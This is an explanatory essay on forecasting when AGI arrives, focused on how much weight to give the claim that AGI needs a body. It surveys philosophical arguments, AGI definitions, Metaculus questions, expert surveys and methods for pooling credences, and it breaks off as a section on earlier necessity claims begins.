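# Weighting the claim that AGI needs a body in forecasts of when AGI arrives

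## What the claim says and why it matters for dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as people across a very wide range of tasks. Some researchers think AGI needs a body, or needs to learn by acting in the physical world. This is the necessity claim. Others think it is false, and a forecaster can easily be unsure who is right.

The claim matters for dates because bodily skill has been hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers far more easily than they could get the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, a remark that Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes in her account of why AI forecasts so often turn out overconfident. If AGI needs such skills, or needs the learning that comes with them, its date depends on robotics as well as on software.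 If it doesn't, robots could stay clumsy for thirty years without holding AGI up at all. (Some definitions of AGI count physical work among the tasks, and then a body is necessary by definition. A forecaster has to settle that before giving any probability.)

### A forecast is a distribution

People usually state an AGI forecast as a year, but a forecaster's beliefs are better written as a probability for every date, with some probability left over for "never". These probabilities add up to 100% and together are called a distribution. Here is a small one with made-up numbers.

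| When AGI arrives | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 15% | 15% |
| 2031–2035 | 35% | 50% |
| 2036–2045 | 25% | 75% |
| 2046–2060 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | – |

The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely, here the end of 2035. The 90th percentile is the date by which it is 90% likely, here the end of 2060, and other percentiles work the same way. The distribution is lopsided, with nine years between 2026 and the median but another twenty-five between the median and the 90th percentile. Forecasters call the probability on dates far later than the median, including "never", the right tail. The last row of the table is in the right tail, and most people would also include the row above it.

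If the forecaster became convinced that everything in the last row meant "never", the median and the 90th percentile would not change. The average date would become undefined, because "never" has no date to average.

Real forecasts have this shape too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a definition that leaves out physical work. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under this uncertainty, gives his 2026 figures. His most probable year is 2028, but he puts only 27% on arrival by then. His median is 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Most of his probability therefore falls outside the years 2029 to 2031.

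Claims can have probabilities as well as dates. A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim being true. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true, and people mix the two up all the time. Take a parcel from abroad that may have to go through customs. The recipient thinks there is a 25% chance that it does. If it does, she gives it a 10% chance of arriving by Friday; if it doesn't, 90%. The 25% is her credence. The 10% and the 90% are conditional probabilities, and she could keep both of them while changing her mind entirely about how likely customs is. (In symbols, the probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A). She thinks it 2.5% likely that the parcel goes through customs and still comes by Friday, and 2.5% divided by 25% is 10%.)

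The claim that AGI needs a body divides a forecast into two cases, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. The forecaster estimates a distribution of arrival dates for each case, then weights each distribution by the probability they assign to that case.

### Why a body might be necessary

A recent version of the claim comes from an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists, engineers and AI researchers. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment, meaning roughly having a body that senses and acts, is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for generally intelligent agents. They point out that every agent people agree to call intelligent has a body, and that an evolutionary line connects the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees with that of humans. For a forecaster, the qualification in brackets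 means that capable robots would remove one obstacle, but AGI might still be some way off.

There are few known minds to generalize from, though. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer, tries to list the conditions for general intelligence. Bakshi counts human intelligence as the only available example, and so asks whether each proposed condition is necessary for any general intelligence or is just something humans happen to have. Supporters of the necessity claim therefore need to explain why nothing else could do what the body does.

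One such reason concerns how words get their meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which explains symbols by means of other symbols. Someone who already had a language and knew the world might manage it, much as cryptologists decipher ancient scripts. But a person learning a first language this way would never find out what any symbol meant, and Harnad adds that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. His solution is to connect some words directly to the senses. Suppose a system has learned from its sensors to pick out horses and stripes, and has words for both. If "zebra" is then defined as a horse with stripes, the new word inherits the connection, and the system could recognise a zebra on first meeting one.

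The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a more radical position in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) summarizes his view as saying that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that inner models of the world only make the job tractable. Mitchell extends the idea to common sense. She counts the belief that intelligence is "all in the brain" among four fallacies behind overconfident AI forecasts, and cites psychologists and linguists who find that even abstract concepts draw on bodily experience.

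Harnad's position was narrower than the way people use it. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes, his target was symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He hoped that a hybrid of symbols and neural networks would solve the problem. His scheme depends on sensing, and he left motor skills aside, assuming a similar account would cover them. He also wrote in a footnote that grounding is strictly a problem for people modelling the mind. If ungrounded symbols produced all the performance that AI researchers want, nobody would have reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. But he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. That suspicion matters most for forecasting AGI, because such forecasts are about what a system can do.

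The other main reason for thinking that AGI needs a body is how children learn. People become competent over years of handling things and copying those around them, in real time. Fellous and colleagues contrast this with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting words in enormous quantities of text. Such a model has one long, expensive round of training, after which its connections stay fixed while people use it, whereas a human goes on learning over seconds, hours and decades. Infants also pick up language from far less material, with the help of their bodies and other people. Mitchell likewise thinks that machine common sense will require the basic grasp of space, time, causality, objects and living things that infants have, and she recalls Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that programmers try to simulate a child's mind before an adult's. But she calls this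 infant knowledge "perhaps innate". To the extent that it is, it comes from evolution rather than from a child's own years of experience.

A mind might also need a body to develop but not to keep working afterwards. At a workshop recorded in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a participant raised the case of patients with locked-in syndrome, some of whom have written books by blinking. The participant said that these patients developed their abilities by interacting with the world, but that past interaction does not explain what they can do now. Others replied that the outside world could still partly determine the content of such a patient's thoughts. The developmental version of the claim is the more natural one for AI, since it requires a system to have physical experience at some point but allows the finished system to run in a data centre.

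### The reply

Opponents of the claim can accept that words must be connected to something outside language to have meaning, but deny that this requires a body. An AI may be able to learn from text, video and simulated worlds what it would have learned through a body.

Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as having motivation, prediction, an understanding of causality and the ability to learn from experience, and argue that none of these requires a body. Prediction needs no grounding, they say, since language models predict text very well from its statistics. Motivation needs an outside source of value to tell better states from worse ones, and human feedback can be that source. Understanding causes requires acting and seeing what changes, which an agent can do in any environment with consistent rules. For learning from experience, they point to programs that reached superhuman play at chess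 and Go by trial and error. As an example of intelligence without a body, they imagine a language model that works on the internet, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain sum by a deadline. A human helper transfers the money and gets past websites' checks against bots, but every idea has to come from the model. A sceptic could object that the system still relies on the helper's body.

They concede that building a rich and consistent digital world is hard, so they expect AI to arise first from embodiment, though they hold that it could arise without it. This matters for dates because a body could be the quickest way to AGI even if it isn't the only way. Someone who rejects the claim that AGI needs a body may still expect the first AGI to have learned in a robot.

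In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) challenges a related thesis, that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. He finds no good reason to think that a being with no senses at all could not judge that one plus one is two. He argues that research on human concepts supports the weak view that some of them depend on the senses or the body, but gives much less support to the strong view that all of them do. A being without senses would only partly grasp "red" or "painful", and it would not know how to ride a bicycle.

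Chalmers also reports evidence about language models. The text-only version of GPT-4, a 2023 model, typically scored the same as or very close to the version that also took images on law-school exams and similar tests. Ellie Pavlick and colleagues found that models trained on text about colours and directions arrange them internally in nearly the same pattern as models that also have other kinds of input. Other researchers have adapted the representations of text-only models to control bodily action with only brief extra training. None of this settles how capable a text-only system can become. A written exam tests little of what such a system lacks, and Chalmers claims only that missing senses do not rule out thought.

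Part of the disagreement is about what "embodiment" means. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated agent as embodied if it senses its surroundings and acts on them in a feedback loop. Ma and Narayanan use the word only for presence in the physical world. An AGI that had learned everything inside a physics simulator would be consistent with Fellous and colleagues' hypothesis but would refute the necessity claim, which concerns physical action.

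### From "may need a body" to a date

Here is a tempting way to get from the claim to a forecast:

> AGI may need a body. Capable robots are decades away. So AGI is decades away.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first sentence is only that AGI "may" need a body, and the conclusion leaves out the "may". It would follow if the first sentence were "AGI needs a body", since nothing can arrive before something it requires. Similarly, the recipient of the parcel thought customs only 25% likely, so she would not conclude that the parcel is weeks away just because customs takes weeks.

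A forecaster who gives 25% credence to the claim that AGI needs a body, and is sure that capable robots are decades off, has reason to put at least 25% of the probability on dates decades off. The slow progress of robots doesn't determine where the other 75% should go, though some of it may well fall on late dates for other reasons. Arguing directly from slow robotics to late AGI gives the same answer at a credence of 5% as at 95%, which also suggests a problem with that argument.

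The claim also contains no estimate of the delay, meaning how much later AGI would arrive if it needs a body than if it doesn't. "Capable robots are decades away" is a forecast about robots, and the delay also depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. If good enough robots arrive in 2047, needing a body delays AGI by two years if it would otherwise have come in 2045, and by seventeen if it would have come in 2030. Both figures assume that AGI follows as soon as the robots are ready, but a body could be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. They also leave open what "capable" means, since a machine that has to learn by acting might need a much less capable body than a robot that can do a plumber's job.

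Ignoring the claim because nobody has proved it would be no better, since that turns "may" into "does not".

To apply a partial belief in the claim that AGI needs a body, a forecaster first defines which tasks AGI has to cover and what counts as a body. The forecaster then chooses a credence for the claim and estimates the delay if it is true. With those estimates, the forecaster can combine the cases where the claim is true and where it is false into one distribution, and decide how much probability to put on very late dates and on "never". The last steps are to check the result for mistakes that push it too late or too early, and to revise it as evidence arrives and time passes.

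## Fixing the question before giving a probability

What a forecaster means by "there is a 25% chance that AGI needs a body" depends on how she defines AGI. If her AGI has to be able to rewire a house, it needs a body by definition, and the probability is 100% whatever she thinks about how minds work. If it only has to do what people do at a desk, it can do the work without a body but may need one to learn how. The necessity claim is about needing a body to learn, and the probability of that could be 25%.

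The definition of AGI also changes the arithmetic. Suppose she expects software to match people at desk work in 2032, and robots to be good enough for wiring in 2045. If AGI includes wiring, it arrives in 2045, and she is uncertain only about the two dates, so her 25% credence that AGI needs a body doesn't apply. If she applied it anyway, she would put 75% of the probability on 2032, when she expects no robot to be able to do the wiring. But if AGI means desk work, 2032 is her date assuming AGI doesn't need a body. She then needs another date assuming it does, which gets 25% of the weight, while 2032 gets 75%.

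### Definitions with and without physical work

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from test results, but explicitly leaves out motor skills and touch to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". The theory itself includes physical abilities. One standard list of sixteen broad abilities, reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), includes touch, smell, the sense of movement, and the speed and control of movement. Another definition of AGI could reasonably include them.

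Defining AGI by mental abilities still leaves open whether it needs a body. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that when researchers applied the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues to AI systems of 2024 and 2025, the systems did well on knowledge and badly on more basic abilities, above all on storing long-term memories. That ability is close to the continuous learning that Fellous and colleagues find in people but not in language models. If storing long-term memories turned out to depend on acting in the world, AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it would need a body, although no part of their test involves moving anything.

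Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, has several thresholds instead of one. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, it separates depth, or how well a system does particular tasks, from breadth, or how wide a range of tasks it can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the framework by adding a list of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. The tasks in both frameworks are mental, so a forecaster who uses them needs a credence in the necessity claim.

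Other definitions leave it unclear whether AGI requires robots. OpenAI's founding charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, object that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. If nursing, building and farming can all be excluded, robots are unnecessary. Some forecasts include no definition. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 ends its predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an article in Korean on whether anyone can grade that prediction, points out that it is the only AGI prediction in his comparison without a definition. A forecaster can't tell whether Benaich's date assumes that AGI needs robots, so she can't easily use it to estimate when AGI will arrive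 with robots or without them.

Two definitions that both include physical work can still produce very different dates. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better than people, and "full automation of labor", meaning machines that can do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues give the medians as 2047 and 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates ought to be close together. The 69-year gap can't be the time it takes to add a body, because both definitions include physical work such as laying bricks and therefore already require capable robots.

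Sarma and colleagues treat this as a framing effect, in which people give different answers to different descriptions of much the same thing. The answers also change quickly. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. Elsewhere, the review uses "high-level machine intelligence" for a lower bar, the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition doesn't clearly require robots, since "most" might exclude manual trades. A forecaster who uses the 2047 figure has to check that she quotes the right definition with it.

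### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, combines its users' forecasts on two questions that seem suited to this problem. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), previously titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, involves no robot. The other question asks about the "first general AI system" and includes a robot in its criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies that question, with its rules, to another forecasting site. Each Metaculus question requires a single unified system to meet all four of its criteria.

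| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on a Winograd test, which checks whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a large question-and-answer set |
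| Problem-solving | A score at the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% of interview-level problems in a programming benchmark, with one answer allowed per problem |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari with robot hands, from written instructions |

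In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. The table below gives the median Metaculus displayed for each question at four points in time.

| Date | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
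| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The gap doesn't measure the time that robots add to AGI, because all four criteria differ and only one of them concerns a robot. If the first general AI arrives late, the two-hour Turing test may be the cause, even if robots have been assembling model cars for years. A system that meets the criteria that look harder also doesn't automatically meet the others. Developers have little reason to keep SAT papers out of their training data, so the limit of ten exams could delay weakly general AI for reasons unrelated to ability. The "first general" system could in principle arrive before the "weakly general" one.

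The gap could also be too small. The robot only has to assemble one model car once, and a credible statement from the developers can replace the demonstration. A robot that manages this may still be a long way from doing a plumber's job.

Comparing medians hides how uneven the gap is. Beside each median Metaculus prints a range. In late October 2026 the range for weakly general AI ran from September 2026 to November 2029, and the range for the first general AI from March 2028 to October 2036. The early ends are a year and a half apart and the late ends almost seven years. Any single number for the gap leaves out this difference, which matters most for late dates. (The early end for weakly general AI had already passed. The rules allow for this, because the question resolves to the date on which someone first publicly described the system, even if the judges rule on it later.)

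The gap can also shrink without good news about robots. It shrank by a year between October 2025 and June 2026, and about two thirds of that change came from the median forecast for weakly general AI moving later.

The gap is poor evidence about whether AGI needs a body, mainly because the car is part of the definition. A forecaster certain that AGI doesn't need a body would still expect a question that includes the car to resolve later than the same question without it. And if even the skills on the weakly general list required a body, weakly general AI would also have to wait for physical learning, which would shrink the gap. At best, the gap is a rough hint for the separate task of estimating the delay if AGI does need a body.

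### A later date without a robot

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted in April and May 2026, is the clearest example of why AGI dates should not be compared across definitions. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and it does not need a robot. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions, also gave 80%, with a median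 date of 2047.

The 2050 figure is a conditional median, and quoting it without the condition makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. Multiplying by the 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not combine as one person's answers would.)

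The Institute's date for AGI without a body is 2050, and Metaculus's date for AGI with one is November 2030. Different definitions explain a good part of this nineteen-year gap, so it does not show that requiring a robot brings AGI forward. The Institute's panel had to imagine a system that beats nine in ten professionals in every desk job at a limited price, and most of their colleagues agreeing that it exists. The Metaculus question requires four demonstrations. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms have to choose narrow, checkable targets, which are easier to reach, and that their dates are therefore probably earlier than those of surveys. They also distinguish when a capability first exists from when people widely use it. The Institute's date falls some way past first existence because its definition requires the system to be for sale.

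The forecasters differ as well. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he reports that his own forecasts were also too slow. If he is right, some of the gap between 2030 and 2050 comes from differences between the forecasters and would remain if both groups answered the same question.

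A forecaster can still use these medians, but only as evidence about the event each one describes. She can't subtract one from another to estimate how much later the date becomes when AGI must also do physical work. For that, she has to ask the same people for a date with physical work and a date without it, and hold the other criteria fixed.

### Wording the claim

If the forecaster settles on a mental definition of AGI, she needs a necessity claim that is either true or false. She is in the body-needed case if it is true and the body-not-needed case if it is false.

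People often weigh the claim that AGI needs a body against a rival view, such as the idea that larger language models will become AGI, but both could be wrong. AGI might need a new method of learning that has nothing to do with bodies and that nobody finds until 2070. A forecaster who puts 25% on bodies and 75% on language models leaves no probability for this, so her dates will probably be too early. If the second case is simply that AGI does not need a body, it includes this possibility and therefore some very late dates.

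The claim also needs a rule for simulated bodies, which Fellous and colleagues count as bodies and Ma and Narayanan don't. Either usage can work if the forecaster sticks to it. Suppose she gives 40% to the claim that AGI has to learn by acting in some environment, real or simulated, and 25% to the claim that the environment has to be the physical world. If she attaches a long delay for robotics to the 40%, she wrongly moves 15% of her probability to late dates, because a simulator would be enough in those cases. The narrower usage is more convenient here because the claim is meant to tie the date of AGI to progress with physical machines.

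Video of people cooking, climbing or repairing bicycles shows other people's physical actions. A great deal of it already exists, and a system can learn from it without waiting for robots, so it makes sense to count the claim as false if video is enough for AGI. Ma and Narayanan's point about causes is a reason to doubt that it will be, since nobody watching a film can push the cup an inch further to see whether it falls. That doubt should affect the forecaster's credence in the claim but not how the claim is worded.

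Data from robot arms that people steer by remote control are harder to classify. A system can learn from what the arms sensed and did. The arms are physical machines, but they need none of the skill that makes progress in robotics slow. If the forecaster counts this as a body, her body-needed case should allow for a short delay. If she doesn't, the same possibility belongs in her body-not-needed case, with the same date.

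"Needed" is the word whose meaning is most likely to change partway through the reasoning. It can mean that AGI is impossible without a body, or only that AGI would take longer without one. Suppose that robots would lead to AGI in 2045 and that a route without them would take until 2060. AGI would then arrive in 2045 because of robots, but the claim that it needs a body would be false, because the other route would also have worked. A forecaster who assumes that robots matter only if a body is needed will overlook this and may ignore robots when estimating a date for the case where a body is not needed. A better question for that case is when AGI would arrive by the fastest route, with robots among the routes.

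A forecaster could ask whether the first AGI will have learned in a robot, rather than whether AGI needs a body. The answer would be easier to check afterwards, but this is a different claim, because it could be true even if a body were only a shortcut. An AGI that never had a body would refute the claim that one is needed, but an AGI trained in robots would not prove it, since some other route might have worked a few years later.

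A forecaster could define AGI as a system that can do the non-physical tasks of nearly every occupation about as well as the people who do them for a living, and date its arrival to the first public demonstration. The claim that AGI needs a body would then mean that no method could produce such a system unless it, or another system whose learning it inherited, had at some stage learned by controlling a physical machine. Remote-controlled arms would count as physical machines, but simulators and video of people would not.

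## Choosing a probability for the claim

After wording the claim that AGI needs a body, the forecaster has to decide how likely it is to be true. She can start with the best argument for it, but her confidence in the claim may differ from her confidence in the argument, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

### From an argument to a probability

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how the two are related for catastrophic risks. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, and the chance of a hidden flaw may be much larger than one in a billion. Write X for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is not sound". Then

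P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

where P(X | A) is the conditional probability of X given A. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the cases in which the report is wrong.

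For the necessity claim, X is "AGI needs a body" and A is "this argument for it is sound". A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so P(X | A) is 100%. Suppose the forecaster gives the argument a 30% chance of being sound. If it isn't, she thinks there is still a 10% chance that AGI needs a body for some other reason. Then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

so her credence is 37%. Had she stopped at 30%, she would have treated the failure of one argument as proof that AGI doesn't need a body. The 37% is less exact than it looks, since raising the 10% to 20% would make it 44%.

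The 30% is easier to estimate if she splits the argument into steps. Ord and colleagues split a scientific argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the probabilities that each is good enough. A philosophical argument can be split into its premises. For example, one argument that AGI needs a body is that AGI has to understand causes, and that only acting on physical things can teach this. If she gives the first premise a 90% chance of being true, and the second a one-in-three chance if the first is true, the argument has a 30% chance of being sound.

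The second premise is more doubtful. The report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) has a chapter on embodied AI that favors embodiment. According to the chapter, agents that only watch the world through text or video typically learn correlations, while embodied agents can learn, test and revise models of causes. However, the chapter also describes embodiment as a sufficient basis for this ability but "not strictly necessary".

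Ord and colleagues developed the correction for very small probabilities, where it can matter a great deal. They expect it to matter little when an argument already gives a moderately high probability, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. They estimate the chance of a serious flaw partly from how often journals retract papers, and cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Arguments about minds and bodies have a much worse record, if only because philosophers have argued for both answers and at least one side must be wrong, so the second term adds seven points to the forecaster's credence here.

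The arguments against the claim should also affect the 10%. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that Ma and Narayanan have a sound argument that a body is unnecessary. Their argument and the one from causes can't both be sound, so there is a 30% chance that neither is. She applied the 10% to the 70% chance that the argument from causes fails, which added seven points to her probability for the claim. If Ma and Narayanan's argument would rule the claim out, all seven points have to come from the 30% chance that neither argument is sound, which means giving the claim a 23% chance in that case. If that seems wrong to her, she should change the 10%.

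Even if Ma and Narayanan's argument is sound, the claim's probability might not fall to zero, because they define intelligence by four abilities and acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. They consider the objection that physical intuition requires a body, and answer that this may be true but that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That answer works less well for a forecaster whose definition of AGI includes the desk work of architects and mechanical engineers, which may require physical intuition.

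The arguments for a body from word meaning, causation and child development all assume that text, video and simulators can't replace physical contact. If that assumption is false, all three fail together. Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. If three independent arguments each had a 30% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Because these three share an assumption, the chance is much closer to 30% than to 66%.

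### What experts think

Expert opinion could supply a probability more directly, but no one has asked experts whether AGI needs a body. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked a similar question in 2012 and 2013. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, and they could choose any number of seventeen options. Embodied systems were chosen by 34.9%, compared with 35.5% for large datasets and 47.9% for cognitive science.

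"Contributes" is much weaker than "necessary". The percentages for all the options add up to more than 470%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five. If a tick had meant "necessary", the average respondent would have thought machine intelligence needed nearly five approaches at once. The share who thought a body necessary was therefore probably well below 34.9%.

Only 4.1% ticked robotics, so at least seven in eight of the people who chose embodied systems did not. Perhaps they had simulated bodies in mind, or expected the useful ideas to come from outside robotics. Müller and Bostrom wondered whether people who favoured embodied systems would predict later dates, but found no relevant correlation.

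About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of the authors organised or hosted. All the replies also predate large language models, so they are poor evidence of what researchers think now.

The AAAI report has newer figures, but its questions don't address the claim any more directly. Of its survey respondents, 31% chose to answer the questions on embodied AI, and three quarters of these agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Asked whether research on embodied AI requires robots or can use simulated worlds, 52% called robots useful and 20% called them essential. That 20% were describing what research on embodied AI needs, and they could consistently think that AGI doesn't need embodied AI at all. The group was also self-selected, as AAAI warns, and three quarters of it found the subject at least somewhat relevant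 to their own work.

Another result from the AAAI survey is easier to misuse. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That group presumably includes people who think AGI needs a robot, as well as people who think it needs better memory or explicit symbolic reasoning and have no interest in robots.

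Even if a poll asked the right question, the share of experts who said yes might not equal their average credence. If a hundred experts each thought the claim 30% likely, their average credence would be 30%, but none of them would say that AGI needs a body. If thirty were certain that it does and seventy that it doesn't, the average would be the same, but thirty would say yes. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) makes a related complaint, arguing that surveys that ask researchers for predictions hide how uncertain and varied scientific opinion is.

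Without a poll, a forecaster may rely on her impression of what the field believes, which can be badly wrong. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed people who work on language processing, asking for their own opinions and for guesses at how many of their colleagues would agree. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They were guessing about their own profession, so an outsider who has mostly heard from famous researchers could easily do worse.

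### What the named positions claim

A forecaster can compare published positions with her own wording of the claim. Among supporters of embodiment, Fellous and colleagues come closest to asserting that AGI needs a body, since they hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for generally intelligent agents. But they also suggest that embodiment may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already be showing, to "actual" general intelligence. This distinction does not matter to a forecaster who defines AGI by what a system can do. By her definition, a simulated general intelligence that did the desk work of nearly every occupation would be AGI, so their hypothesis could be true even if her claim that AGI needs a body were false.

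*LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) also argues for the embodied approach, but suggests that embodiment is better understood as situated action than as having a body. Situated action is, roughly, action that takes place in and responds to a particular setting, so a program working on the internet might count. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examines how leading Chinese AI scientists see embodiment as a remedy for the limits of large statistical models in pursuing AGI. Other remedies may exist, so this view is also weaker than the claim that AGI needs a body.

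Opponents of the claim also often argue for less than they seem to. Bakshi accepts that several lines of evidence connect human concepts with the senses and movement, but thinks the claim that no disembodied system could reach general intelligence "goes beyond the available evidence". Someone who gives the claim a 30% probability could agree with all of that. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues that people's notion of general intelligence shouldn't depend on a particular kind of body, and predicts that any intelligence chatbots develop will differ from the human kind. This is mainly a point about which systems to call intelligent. Engineers could accept it and still find that they can't build a system with human breadth unless it learns in a robot.

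Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they argue that people get credit for general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided. If current language models were AGI in the forecaster's sense, they would refute the claim that AGI needs a body, unless they had inherited something learned with a physical machine. But she is waiting for a system that can do the non-physical tasks of nearly every occupation, and she could agree with Chen and colleagues about intelligence without thinking that such a system exists. Ma and Narayanan deny most directly that AGI needs a body, but they expect AI to arise first from embodiment, probably, so they give little support to someone who wants to ignore robots.

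Few of these people assert or deny the claim as the forecaster has worded it. She can't simply count the people on each side, and she should be careful about assigning someone a credence of 95% or 5% just because they argued for one side.

### Pooling credences that disagree

Suppose a forecaster asks three people she respects how likely it is that AGI needs a body, and they answer 5%, 20% and 80%. The plain average is 35%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The three odds are 1/19, 1/4 and 4. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 0.375, which corresponds to a probability of 27%.

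If one of the three has the right credence and the forecaster has no idea which, she should give each a one-third chance of being right, which produces the average, 35%. The average is also hard for one person to move far. The table below changes only the lowest credence and keeps the others at 20% and 80%.

| Lowest credence | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 27% |
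| 1% | 34% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 9% |
| 0% | 33% | 0% |

Combining people's estimates with the geometric mean of odds gives the claim a probability of zero if even one person is certain it is false, however good everyone else's reasons are. This is a serious drawback in a debate where many people are confident.

But the average has the opposite fault, since it barely changes when someone moves from 5% to 0.1%. That move cuts the odds about fiftyfold, and the person may have had excellent evidence for it. The geometric mean of odds reflects the size of the change. It also gives the same answer whether people pool their credences before or after they all update on the same new evidence, while the average generally doesn't. So the geometric mean is better when extreme credences come from evidence, and the average is better when some people are probably just overconfident.

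Track records would help tell these groups apart, but Sarma and colleagues find that too few AGI forecasts have resolved to check how reliable anyone is. They also note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Neither method adds up separate evidence. If all three people said 20%, both methods would give 20%. But if each had started at 50% and moved down to 20% because of independent evidence, the combined evidence would justify a probability of about 1.5%. Staying near 20% makes sense because people who disagree about embodiment have mostly read the same arguments and seen the same AI systems.

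The method used to combine estimates often matters less than whether everyone answered the same question. Suppose the person who said 80% was counting simulated bodies, and would give only 30% to the claim that AGI has to learn with a physical machine. Using 30% instead lowers the average from 35% to 18% and the geometric mean of odds from 27% to 15%. That correction changes the result by 12 to 17 points, while switching methods changes it by 8 points before the correction and 3 points after.

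### The record of earlier necessity claims

People have claimed for decades that AI could not do some task without some ingredient. If such claims usually turn out false, the forecaster has a reason to lower her credence that AGI needs a body.

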